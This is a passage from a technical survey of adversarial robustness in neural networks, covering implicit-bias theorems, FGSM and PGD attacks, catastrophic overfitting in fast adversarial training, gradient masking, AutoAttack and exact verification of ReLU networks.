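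$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{k\ \text{positive}}\max(0,\mu_k\cdot x)^p-\sum_{k\ \text{negative}}\max(0,\mu_k\cdot x)^p .$$

Suppose a perturbation lowers μ_k·x for the input's own cluster from 1 to 1 − a and raises it for each negative cluster k from 0 to b_k. For p ≥ 2, the sum of the b_k^p is at most (Σb_k²)^{p/2}, so spreading the perturbation over many clusters no longer helps. The label can change only if √(Σb_k²) is at least 1 − a, which requires a perturbation of length at least √2/2, or about 0.71. This is half the distance between two centres and doesn't shrink as the number of clusters grows. The ReLU network's limit with ten clusters is 0.32.

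Min and Vidal prove that both limits also hold with high probability for noisy inputs, if the noise is small enough. But these theorems are about the two explicit functions, and Min and Vidal only conjecture that gradient flow from small random weights finds them. They support the conjecture with an analysis of early training on the exact centres and simulations with ten clusters. According to Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), Min and Vidal (2025) later proved in *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs* that networks trained by gradient flow are robust. The proof again covers shallow networks with the modified activation, trained on clustered data.

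On MNIST, Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones. Networks with a larger p had higher robust accuracy under an adaptive version of PGD, and slightly higher ordinary accuracy. But the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the explanation for clustered data does not directly account for the improvement.

They found similar gains on Caltech-256 photographs, using features from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. The ResNet's weights stayed fixed, and only the two-layer network on top used the new activation, so the experiment does not show how implicit bias affects a residual network.

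### How long it takes to reach the limit

Most of the theorems on implicit bias describe training that never stops. Smorodinsky and colleagues calculated how quickly gradient descent approaches the limit in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*. They chose a very small case, a network with one input and two ReLUs,

$$N(x)=\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2),$$

trained on one negative point at −1 and one positive point at 1. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points, and gradient flow converges to it. Gradient descent with a fixed small step size η gets there too, but after t steps the boundary is still off by an amount of order 1/ln t, for almost all initial weights that classify both points correctly.

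The slow rate comes from the exponential loss. Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, every step raises w₁ and b₁ by (η/2) exp(−w₁ − b₁). Their difference stays the same, while their sum grows like ln(ηt). The other neuron behaves in the same way, with w₂ becoming more negative. The boundary is at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

After t steps of size η, the error eventually shrinks like C/ln(ηt), where the constant C depends on the initial weights. If C is 1, an error of 0.01 requires ln(ηt) to be about 100, which takes roughly 10⁴⁴ steps at η = 0.05.

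In this example, the network becomes quite robust long before it reaches the best possible margin. Most of the training that Smorodinsky and colleagues call prohibitively slow is spent on the last part of the way there. With the same constant and step size, about 440,000 steps are enough to reduce the error to 0.1. The constant is also usually smaller than 1. They found that it exceeds 1 in only about 10% of runs that classify both points correctly under He initialisation, and their formula for its distribution gives a median of about 0.38.

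The margin can also shrink before it grows. If the biases start at zero, the boundary starts at exactly 0, but unequal initial weights then push it away, and it returns only at the logarithmic rate. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, since a small network like this one could be part of a larger one, but they do not prove it.

If training approaches its limit slowly, that would weaken the case for fragility as well as the case for robustness, because the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues also describe limits. A network trained for a normal number of epochs may still be far from them.

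### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024), Gao, Lu and colleagues start from the outputs of a trained network instead of the training process. They argue that networks often use only a small part of the information that separates the classes, so an attacker needs to change only that part.

The simplest theorem is about a two-layer network without nonlinearities. The training set has d points, each with d independent Gaussian coordinates and its own class. The theorem assumes that the network fits these points perfectly, with logit 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. With high probability, a perturbation whose size does not depend on d then changes the label.

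This follows from the geometry of the training points. The logit for class i must be zero at the d − 1 other points, so its gradient must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves one possible direction. The point x_i has length about √d, but its component in this direction has a typical size of only 1. The network uses only that component of x_i, so an attacker can change the classification by removing it and adding a small component for another class. This takes a perturbation of length about 2. With d = 3,072, a classifier that picks the nearest training point tolerates perturbations of length up to about 39.

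Gao and colleagues use this comparison to criticise explanations based only on the difference between random and worst-case perturbations. By their estimate, the nearest-point classifier tolerates random perturbations of order d and worst-case ones of order √d, while the network tolerates random perturbations of order √d and worst-case ones of constant order. Both classifiers are weaker in the worst case by a factor of √d, so this factor alone cannot explain why the network is more fragile. Gao and colleagues attribute the fragility more to the gradient's direction than to its length. The gradient for class i is almost perpendicular to x_i, as it is in random networks.

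But the example depends on having as many training points as input dimensions. With half as many points, a typical point has a component of length 39 perpendicular to all the others, and a linear network could use these components to classify the points much more robustly. The theorem also assumes the outputs a trained network should have, so it doesn't involve training. Other theorems in the paper cover deeper and nonlinear networks, under different assumptions about the weights. They also cover numbers of training points that grow exponentially with d.

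Gao and colleagues report that their theory matches experiments on trained networks "remarkably well", including networks for ImageNet. This agreement supports the theory as a description of these networks, but other explanations also predict small adversarial perturbations and gradients nearly perpendicular to the input. Showing that feature compression is the root cause would require a test for which the explanations predict different results.

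### Which networks the theorems cover

| Result | Network | Data | Training | Conclusion | Explicit attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | any on which training is lazy | while weights stay near their start | fragile | yes, one gradient step |
| Melamed and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | in a low-dimensional subspace | finite | fragile outside the subspace | yes |
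| Vardi and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | few, nearly perpendicular points | infinite | fragile on training points | yes, from the data |
| Frei and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | nearly perpendicular clusters | infinite | accurate but fragile on test points | yes, from the cluster centres |
| Min and Vidal, 2024 | two-layer, modified activation | perpendicular clusters | outcome conjectured | robust | not applicable |
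| Smorodinsky and colleagues | two ReLUs | two points on a line | finite | slow approach to the best margin | no, the boundary is known exactly |
| Gao and colleagues, simplest theorem | two-layer linear | d Gaussian points, d classes | none, perfect fit assumed | fragile | yes |

The results on margin maximisation do not directly extend to deep residual networks because the convergence theorem behind them requires a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all parameters by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. A residual block breaks this rule because the identity in its skip connection does not grow with the weights. Batch normalisation also breaks it because it cancels any rescaling of the convolution before it. Frei and colleagues mention an extension to a wider class called quasi-homogeneous networks, but convergence to a large margin would not by itself prove fragility. The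 two-layer proofs of fragility also rely on the formula that expresses each neuron's weights as a sum of training inputs. In a deep network, this formula would involve the outputs of earlier layers, which change during training and need not be nearly perpendicular even if the images are.

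## How well do attacks work on trained residual networks, and when does local linearity fail?

One FGSM step of 8/255 makes a standard residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, misclassify about 70% of the images it had classified correctly. With 20 smaller PGD steps within the same limit, the share is about 99%. For a version ten times as wide, the shares are about 66% and 96%. These figures follow from experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who also trained copies of both networks on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. The table shows accuracy on all 10,000 test images, with every attack limited to 8/255 per coordinate.

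| Network | Training images | No attack | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
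| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

### The gap between one step and twenty

For at least 26.7% of the test images, PGD finds an adversarial example within 8/255 for the normally trained standard network and FGSM does not, as in the network with two ReLUs. If the loss were exactly linear across the box, both attacks would end at the same corner and succeed on the same images. But their different results do not prove that the logits are nonlinear, because with three or more classes FGSM can also miss an adversarial example of a linear classifier.

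The column for FGSM after a random step gives further evidence. If the loss were linear, a random first step could only waste part of the allowed perturbation. On the normally trained networks it makes the attack stronger, so the gradient at the image gives a worse attack direction than the gradient at a random point nearby. On the PGD-trained networks the random step weakens the attack, as it would on a linear loss, and the gap between FGSM and PGD is only 8 to 10 points.

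Mądry and colleagues also plotted the loss along the paths to the attacked images. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster close to the original image, but PGD always reached a higher loss towards the edge of the box. Some of the adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so the gradient predicted that they would lower the loss.

PGD can beat FGSM even when its gradients come from a different network. The standard network had 1.4% accuracy on adversarial examples made with seven PGD steps on the wide network, compared with 27.5% on those made with one FGSM step using the standard network's own gradient.

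### Two ways to measure local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest error that the gradient's prediction makes anywhere in the box. With g for the gradient of the loss at x, the measure is

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)-\delta\cdot g\big| .$$

This leads directly to a bound on the loss. The change in the loss is the predicted change δ·g plus an error, and by definition the error is at most γ. The triangle inequality then gives

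$$|L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)| \;\le\; |\delta\cdot g|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x) \;\le\; \varepsilon\|g\|_1+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

The proof uses the gradient only at x, so the bound also holds for a ReLU network if x is not on a region boundary. If L(x, y) plus the right-hand side is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half throughout the box, so the box contains no adversarial example. But Qin and colleagues estimate γ with 50 steps of gradient search, which can miss the largest error, so their estimates do not certify robustness.

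The measure also limits how far FGSM can fall short of the highest loss in the box. FGSM raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, and no perturbation in the box can raise it by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, so the gap is at most 2γ.

Qin and colleagues measured γ on 28-layer wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. γ was of order 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps and of order 0.1 for those trained with four or more. A loss of 10 means that the correct class has a probability of about 0.005%, so an error of that size makes the linear prediction of the loss useless. Under their strongest attack, robust accuracy was 0% for the networks trained with one or two steps and about 46% for the other three.

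In most of their other experiments, Qin and colleagues replace the ReLU with the smooth function softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). Those networks have no linear regions, but local linearity can still hold or fail in them.

The second measure comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

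$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\big],$$

where each coordinate of η is uniform between −ε and ε. The value is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the random point is at an l2 distance of about 1.0, compared with 1.74 for a full FGSM step.

The two measures can give different results. For example, a linear classifier with two classes might have a margin of 2 that a perturbation in the box can lower to −2. The gradient of the loss always has the same direction, so the alignment is 1. But the cross-entropy loss curves upwards, so the linear approximation gives a loss of 0.60 at the worst point, while the true loss is 2.13. This makes γ 1.52. Alignment also leaves out the gradient's length and averages over random points, while γ depends on the worst point, which an attacker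 is more likely to look for.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 for a newly initialised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The rough calculation for random networks gives about 0.84 for 17 plain layers, although skip connections should raise it. They also proved that alignment is at least 0.5 for a random network with a single convolutional layer, in the limit of many filters and image patches. In this limit, alignment equals the probability that a ReLU on at x stays on after the noise is added. Because the noise is symmetric, it raises the ReLU's input at least half the time, which keeps the ReLU on.

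### How a network learns to resist only FGSM

Adversarial training has to generate new attacks for every batch of images because the weights keep changing. With ten PGD steps, a batch requires about eleven gradient computations instead of one, so researchers tried FGSM instead. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the standard network trained on FGSM examples classified 90.9% of FGSM images correctly but none of the PGD images. It also did better on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, which suggests that the perturbation itself contained information about the label.

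The collapse can happen very suddenly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named it catastrophic overfitting, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

1. At first, the gradient is stable across the box. The average loss under PGD is never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM examples are almost the worst possible ones, and training on them makes the network robust to PGD too.
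2. Around epoch 23, gradient alignment drops from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The FGSM and PGD perturbations stop pointing in similar directions.
3. At the same time, accuracy under FGSM jumps from 43.5% to 86.7%, and accuracy under PGD falls from 40.1% to 0.0%.
4. FGSM now produces examples that the network classifies easily, so training on them does little to lower the loss in the rest of the box.

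Training can reach this state because its objective includes the loss at only one perturbed point per image. Training can reduce this objective by lowering the loss throughout the box, or by changing the gradient at x so that FGSM steps to a corner where the loss is low.

To see how the gradient can change so much, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters at ε = 10/255, and it collapsed in the same way. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. This filter's weights and output weights had grown far larger than those of the other filters. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

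On a clean image, the filter's output is mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs are off. After a little random noise, nearly half of them are on. If this filter dominates the network and all its output weights have the same size, the alignment is

$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_x\,n_{x+\eta}}},$$

where n_x and n_{x+η} count the ReLUs that are on at each point and n_both counts those that are on at both. Suppose 1% are on at x and 50% at x + η. Even if the noise switches none of the first group off, the alignment is only 0.01/√(0.01 × 0.5) = 0.14.

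Here the ReLUs that switch supply most of the gradient, whereas in the wide random networks thousands could switch without much effect because each contributed only a tiny part of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so this explanation may be incomplete for a ResNet.

The collapse also depends on the dataset and the perturbation size. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM training worked about as well as the alternatives for perturbations up to 6/255. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

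### Shorter steps, random starts and penalties

As a simple fix, *Fast is better than free* measures PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stops when that accuracy drops. This preserves some robustness but can leave the network undertrained. The paper's main method starts FGSM from a random point. It adds uniform noise to the input, takes an FGSM step of 1.25ε, and clips the result to the box.

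The random start helps but doesn't always prevent collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer training, the random start moved the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

One might expect the randomness to help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with ten-step PGD training, forcing every perturbation to a corner of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so examples from the interior of the box made no difference. They argue instead that the random start shortens the perturbation. For a step of size α, they prove that its average l2 length is at most

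$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}} .$$

With a random start and α = 1.25ε, the perturbation is 0.89 times as long as a full FGSM step, or as long as an FGSM step of about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. A shorter step stays closer to where the gradient is accurate, so training with plain FGSM steps of 7/255 should work just as well as the random start. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for full FGSM steps.

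*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different explanation, that random starts help the network recover after a collapse. In one of its experiments, training used FGSM without random starts and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust. The two explanations are compatible, since shorter steps can make collapses rarer and PGD can still repair those that occur.

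Later variants change the noise or the step size. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise and skips the clipping. *SORA* (2026) discusses a method that sets the step size for each image by how similar the noise is to the gradient direction.

A more direct remedy is to penalise local nonlinearity during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign does this by adding one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every ε they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, and in 200-epoch training. But it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that aligning the logits instead of the gradients takes half the training time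 and works better. They then found they could drop the alignment term and keep only the noise on the images.

Qin and colleagues penalise γ instead, together with the change in loss that the gradient predicts. On 1,000 test images, a ResNet-152 trained with this penalty on ImageNet at 4/255 kept 47.0% accuracy under their untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for ordinary adversarial training. Training with the penalty used two steps of inner search instead of 30 and took 7 hours instead of 36.

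### Why training does not recover

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies an early sign of the collapse. Before robustness drops, a few "abnormal" FGSM examples already have a lower loss than the images they started from. Penalizing these examples prevents the collapse with little extra computation. For a ReLU network with fixed weights and batch statistics, the single-region theorem implies that an FGSM step cannot lower the loss while it stays inside one linear region. Every abnormal example must therefore have crossed a boundary into a region with a different gradient.

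*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. The collapse may cause this, since the network is by then training on much easier examples. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a hidden trigger pattern. The comparison fits the result that FGSM-trained networks classify FGSM images better than clean ones.

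Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, argues that accounts based on the attack or the loss don't explain why the network fails to return to its robust state. Pan saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. In the 100 batches around the collapse in robustness, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

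Pan also kept a running average of the weights, with recent weights counting more. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout. Along the straight line in weight space from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does little to correct the drift.

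His remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far. Combined with a training method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images, resetting prevented collapse in all his runs. Without the resets, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Resetting does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

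The measured flatness partly reflects how Pan defines the training loss. He recomputes the FGSM attack at every point on the line, so as the attack weakens, the loss stays low even though the box contains points with higher loss. A flat loss is also hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18, whose accuracy on FGSM test images doubled within an epoch. That should lower the loss considerably. Pan's account does not replace the one based on gradient alignment, because his earliest warning sign is a fall in the cosine between the two attack directions, from 0.79 to 0.32, over 200–300 batches before PGD accuracy collapses.

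### Failed attacks and useless gradients

A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust or because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient no longer points to them. Multiplying all the logits of an ordinary ReLU network by 1,000 is enough to cause gradient masking. The labels, linear regions and distances to the decision boundary stay the same. But for an image with an original margin of 2, the wrong classes now get probabilities of at most e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and neither FGSM nor PGD started at the image can move. An attack that follows the difference between two logits works as well as before.

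*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three kinds of defence that cause them. Some include steps that have no usable derivative or compute it wrongly. Some add randomness, so the gradient changes from one evaluation to the next. Others feed the network's output back into it many times, which makes the gradient explode or vanish. In all three cases the adversarial examples remain, and an attack designed for the defence can often find them.

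Catastrophic overfitting causes unintended gradient masking. Pan found that accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. Three such steps can move a pixel at most 6/255 from where the attack starts, so their smaller range may explain part of the difference.

If adversarial examples computed on another network fool a network more often than examples computed with its own gradients, those gradients are probably masked, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. For example, a wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had 95.1% accuracy on FGSM images computed with its own gradients, but only 53.7% on FGSM images computed with the gradients of a normally trained wide network.

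Such signs can expose masking, but their absence does not rule it out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises the practice of treating the absence of five typical symptoms as proof that the gradients are sound. The symptoms do not cover every case, particularly in defences that inject noise into the network.

### AutoAttack and the best published accuracies

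AutoAttack makes it harder to overestimate robustness by accident. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for a particular defence:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss;
- the same attack with a ratio of logit differences as its loss, which does not change if all logits are multiplied by 1,000;
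- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Different attacks often succeed on different images, so the combined robust accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any one of them. The combined figure is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a defence could be designed specifically to make these four attacks fail.

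RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The page *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website has a copy of its CIFAR-10 table, where the top network has 71.07% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.27% ordinary accuracy. This network, RaWideResNet-70-16, is a modified wide residual network published in 2023 and trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. Newer networks may well have passed it. Pan's ResNet-18, trained with single-step attacks, reaches 50.45% robust accuracy.

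The 47.0% that Qin and colleagues reported for ImageNet at 4/255 dates from 2019, before AutoAttack existed, so it is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures and may no longer be the best result.

### Is a more linear network more robust?

In Qin and colleagues' first experiment, the networks with large γ had no robustness, and the ones with small γ, which were more locally linear, had a good deal. But linearity alone does not make a model robust, since Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression was linear and still fragile.

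A small γ gives little assurance that an image's label will hold if the image is already close to the decision boundary. In a two-class linear classifier, a label that starts with a margin of 2 can change within the box only if γ is at least 0.33, because the cross-entropy loss curves noticeably on the way to the boundary. With a margin of 0.1, the label can change when γ is as small as 0.0012.

Qin and colleagues prove a related bound for networks in general. With p_y for the probability of the correct class,

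$$|\delta\cdot g| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+|e(\delta)|\big)},$$

where e(δ) is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If that error is small and the network is confident, a small γ also limits the slope. This would make a penalty on γ sufficient by itself, but the bound is useful only when the quadratic approximation is good. In their experiments, adding the separate penalty on the slope raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

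The inference may fail badly, judging by one network they trained on CIFAR-10 to reduce only the ordinary loss and γ, with a single step to search for the largest error. Its loss looked smooth around the one test image they plotted, and its ordinary accuracy was 93.0%, but its accuracy under their strongest attack was only 1.6%. With two search steps, robust accuracy was 44.5%. They report γ across the test set only for the two-step network, where it was low, so the one-step network's smoothness on other images is unknown.

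The inference also fails in the other direction, because a network can be robust even when its gradient changes direction quickly, provided the logits never move far enough to close the margin. In the extremely deep random networks that Bartlett and colleagues study, no input has an adversarial example, yet a small perturbation can make the gradient almost perpendicular to its original direction.

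Local linearity makes measurements of robustness more trustworthy. FGSM comes within 2γ of the highest loss, so even this weak attack estimates that loss closely when γ is small. When γ is 10, the estimate can be wrong by almost any amount.

The strength of the attack can change which of two networks looks better. Qin and colleagues compared their penalty with ordinary adversarial training on 28-layer wide residual networks. Under a common 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network had 56.8% accuracy and the one trained with the penalty had 54.2%. Under their strongest attack, which tries every wrong class separately with 200 steps and 20 random starts, the adversarially trained network had 48.8% and the one trained with the penalty had 51.1%.

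## Can linear regions be used to prove that no attack exists?

Yes, but in most trained networks, a proof confined to the linear region around the original image covers only very small perturbations. Verifiers, the programs that search for proofs that no attack exists, therefore analyze many regions at once. They succeed most often on networks trained to be easy to verify, and those networks misclassify many more unaltered images than the networks that best withstand attacks.

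### A certificate from one region

Croce and colleagues compare two of the distances defined earlier, the region radius and the predicted distance to the decision boundary. There are two cases:

- If the predicted distance is no larger than the region radius, the predicted boundary point lies where the prediction is exact, and every closer point keeps its label. The predicted distance is then the true distance.
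- If the predicted distance is larger, the label cannot change within the region radius. The radius is then only a lower bound on the true distance.

In both cases, no adversarial example is closer than the smaller of the two distances. The earlier network with margin M(x) = 3 − max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) illustrates both cases. At x = 1.5, the margin is 0.5 and its slope is −3, so the predicted distance is 0.17. This distance is exact because the nearest region boundary is farther away, at 0.5. At x = 0.5, the starting point used before, the certificate rules out adversarial examples only within the region radius of 0.5, although the nearest one is 1.17 away.

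Since region radii are tiny after ordinary training, Croce and colleagues train networks with a penalty that increases both distances:

$$\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{r_{\text{region}}}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{r_{\text{pred}}}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Here r_pred is negative if the network misclassifies the image. The penalty is zero once the distances exceed the targets γ_B and γ_D. In practice, the penalty averages over several of the nearest boundaries, and the number of boundaries decreases during training.

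With this penalty, a network with one hidden layer gave the exact l2 distance for 99.97% of test images of German traffic signs, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. Its test error was also slightly lower. But the share was only 11% on FashionMNIST and 0.2% on MNIST, and for convolutional networks it never exceeded 0.1%.

Exact distances make it possible to check how good an attack is. On a traffic-sign network, the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations were at least 10% longer than necessary for 18.5% of the test images, and 235% longer in the worst case.

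The penalty on region boundaries mainly makes networks easier to verify. Croce and colleagues trained some one-layer MNIST networks with the full penalty and others with only its decision-boundary term. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average l2 perturbation of 1.69 in both cases, but the certified distance was 0.69 with the full penalty and 0.35 without the region-boundary term. These certificates came from a different verification method, which also works better when fewer ReLUs can switch.

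The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255 per coordinate. The last row is for a method by Wong and Kolter that minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss in the box, an approach called certified training.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
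| Region penalty | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Region penalty and adversarial | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Certified | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

The true robustness of the adversarially trained network could be anywhere between 11.5% and 47.5%. For the network with certified training, the range is less than two percentage points wide.

### Searching every activation pattern

If k ReLUs can switch within the allowed perturbations, there are up to 2ᵏ activation patterns, and an exact proof has to rule out an adversarial example in all of them. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* gives this search to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input z and output y, and suppose z stays between l and u throughout the box, with l < 0 < u. A variable *a*,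 which can only be 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is on:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a).$$

If *a* = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If *a* = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. Skip connections and batch normalisation need no variables like *a*, but max-pooling does. The solver then looks for a point in the box where a wrong class has a larger logit than the correct one. Any such point is an adversarial example, and a proof that the constraints contradict each other shows that none exists. With enough time, the solver must reach one of these two results, so this kind of verifier is called complete.

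The bounds l and u let the verifier skip most of the computation. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU provably never switches and needs no variable *a*. The verifier first computes rough bounds with interval arithmetic, as if all inputs to a neuron took their worst values at once. It solves a slower linear program only where the sign of a ReLU's input is still uncertain.

| Network and training | Data, ε | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Mean time per image |
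|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, PGD | MNIST, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Small convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Large convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Residual, certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

The residual network has nine convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. On average, over 98% of its ReLUs provably keep their state across the box. The other 1,906 allow up to about 10⁵⁷⁴ activation patterns. Yet for at least half of the images, the solver reached an answer without trying both states of any ReLU, and it ran out of time on only 0.31% of all images.

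This places the network's true robustness at 8/255, the usual attack size, between 22.40% and 22.71%. That is almost an exact answer for a residual network, but the network classifies only 27% of unaltered images correctly.

Exact search can also show how often an attack misses adversarial examples. For an MNIST network with certified training at ε = 0.4, robust accuracy appeared to be 60.8% under PGD, but was actually 51.0%. PGD was most likely to miss adversarial examples when the closest one was almost ε away from the original input.

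### Why there is probably no fast exact method

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that could verify every ReLU network quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives this result as the reason verifiers usually compute bounds instead.

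One of these problems is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The annual competition for verifiers has a benchmark made from such problems, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. To see how a ReLU network can express them, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. For the clause above, the ReLU

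$$\max(0,\;x_2-x_1-x_3)$$

outputs 1 if the inputs are all 0 or 1 and violate the clause, and 0 if they satisfy it. For each variable, max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1) is zero only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. One output adds up the violated clauses and another adds up the deviations from 0 and 1. An input that makes both sums zero solves the problem, and a proof that no such input exists shows that the clauses contradict each other. With v variables and c clauses, this takes one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, the same size as in the benchmark.

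NP-hardness is a worst-case result, however. Verification can be quick when training leaves few ReLUs that can switch, as in the residual network above.

### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

A verifier can avoid searching through patterns if it replaces each unstable ReLU with linear bounds. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between −1 and 2. The output is 0 at z = −1 and 2 at z = 2, and the straight line between these two points lies above the ReLU everywhere in between:

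$$\max(0,z)\;\le\;\tfrac23 z+\tfrac23 .$$

The mixed-integer program gives the same line if *a* can take any value between 0 and 1. Its upper constraints are then y ≤ 2*a* and y ≤ z + 1 − *a*, and adding one third of the first to two thirds of the second eliminates *a*. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Song and colleagues use α = u/(u − l), here 2/3, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one.

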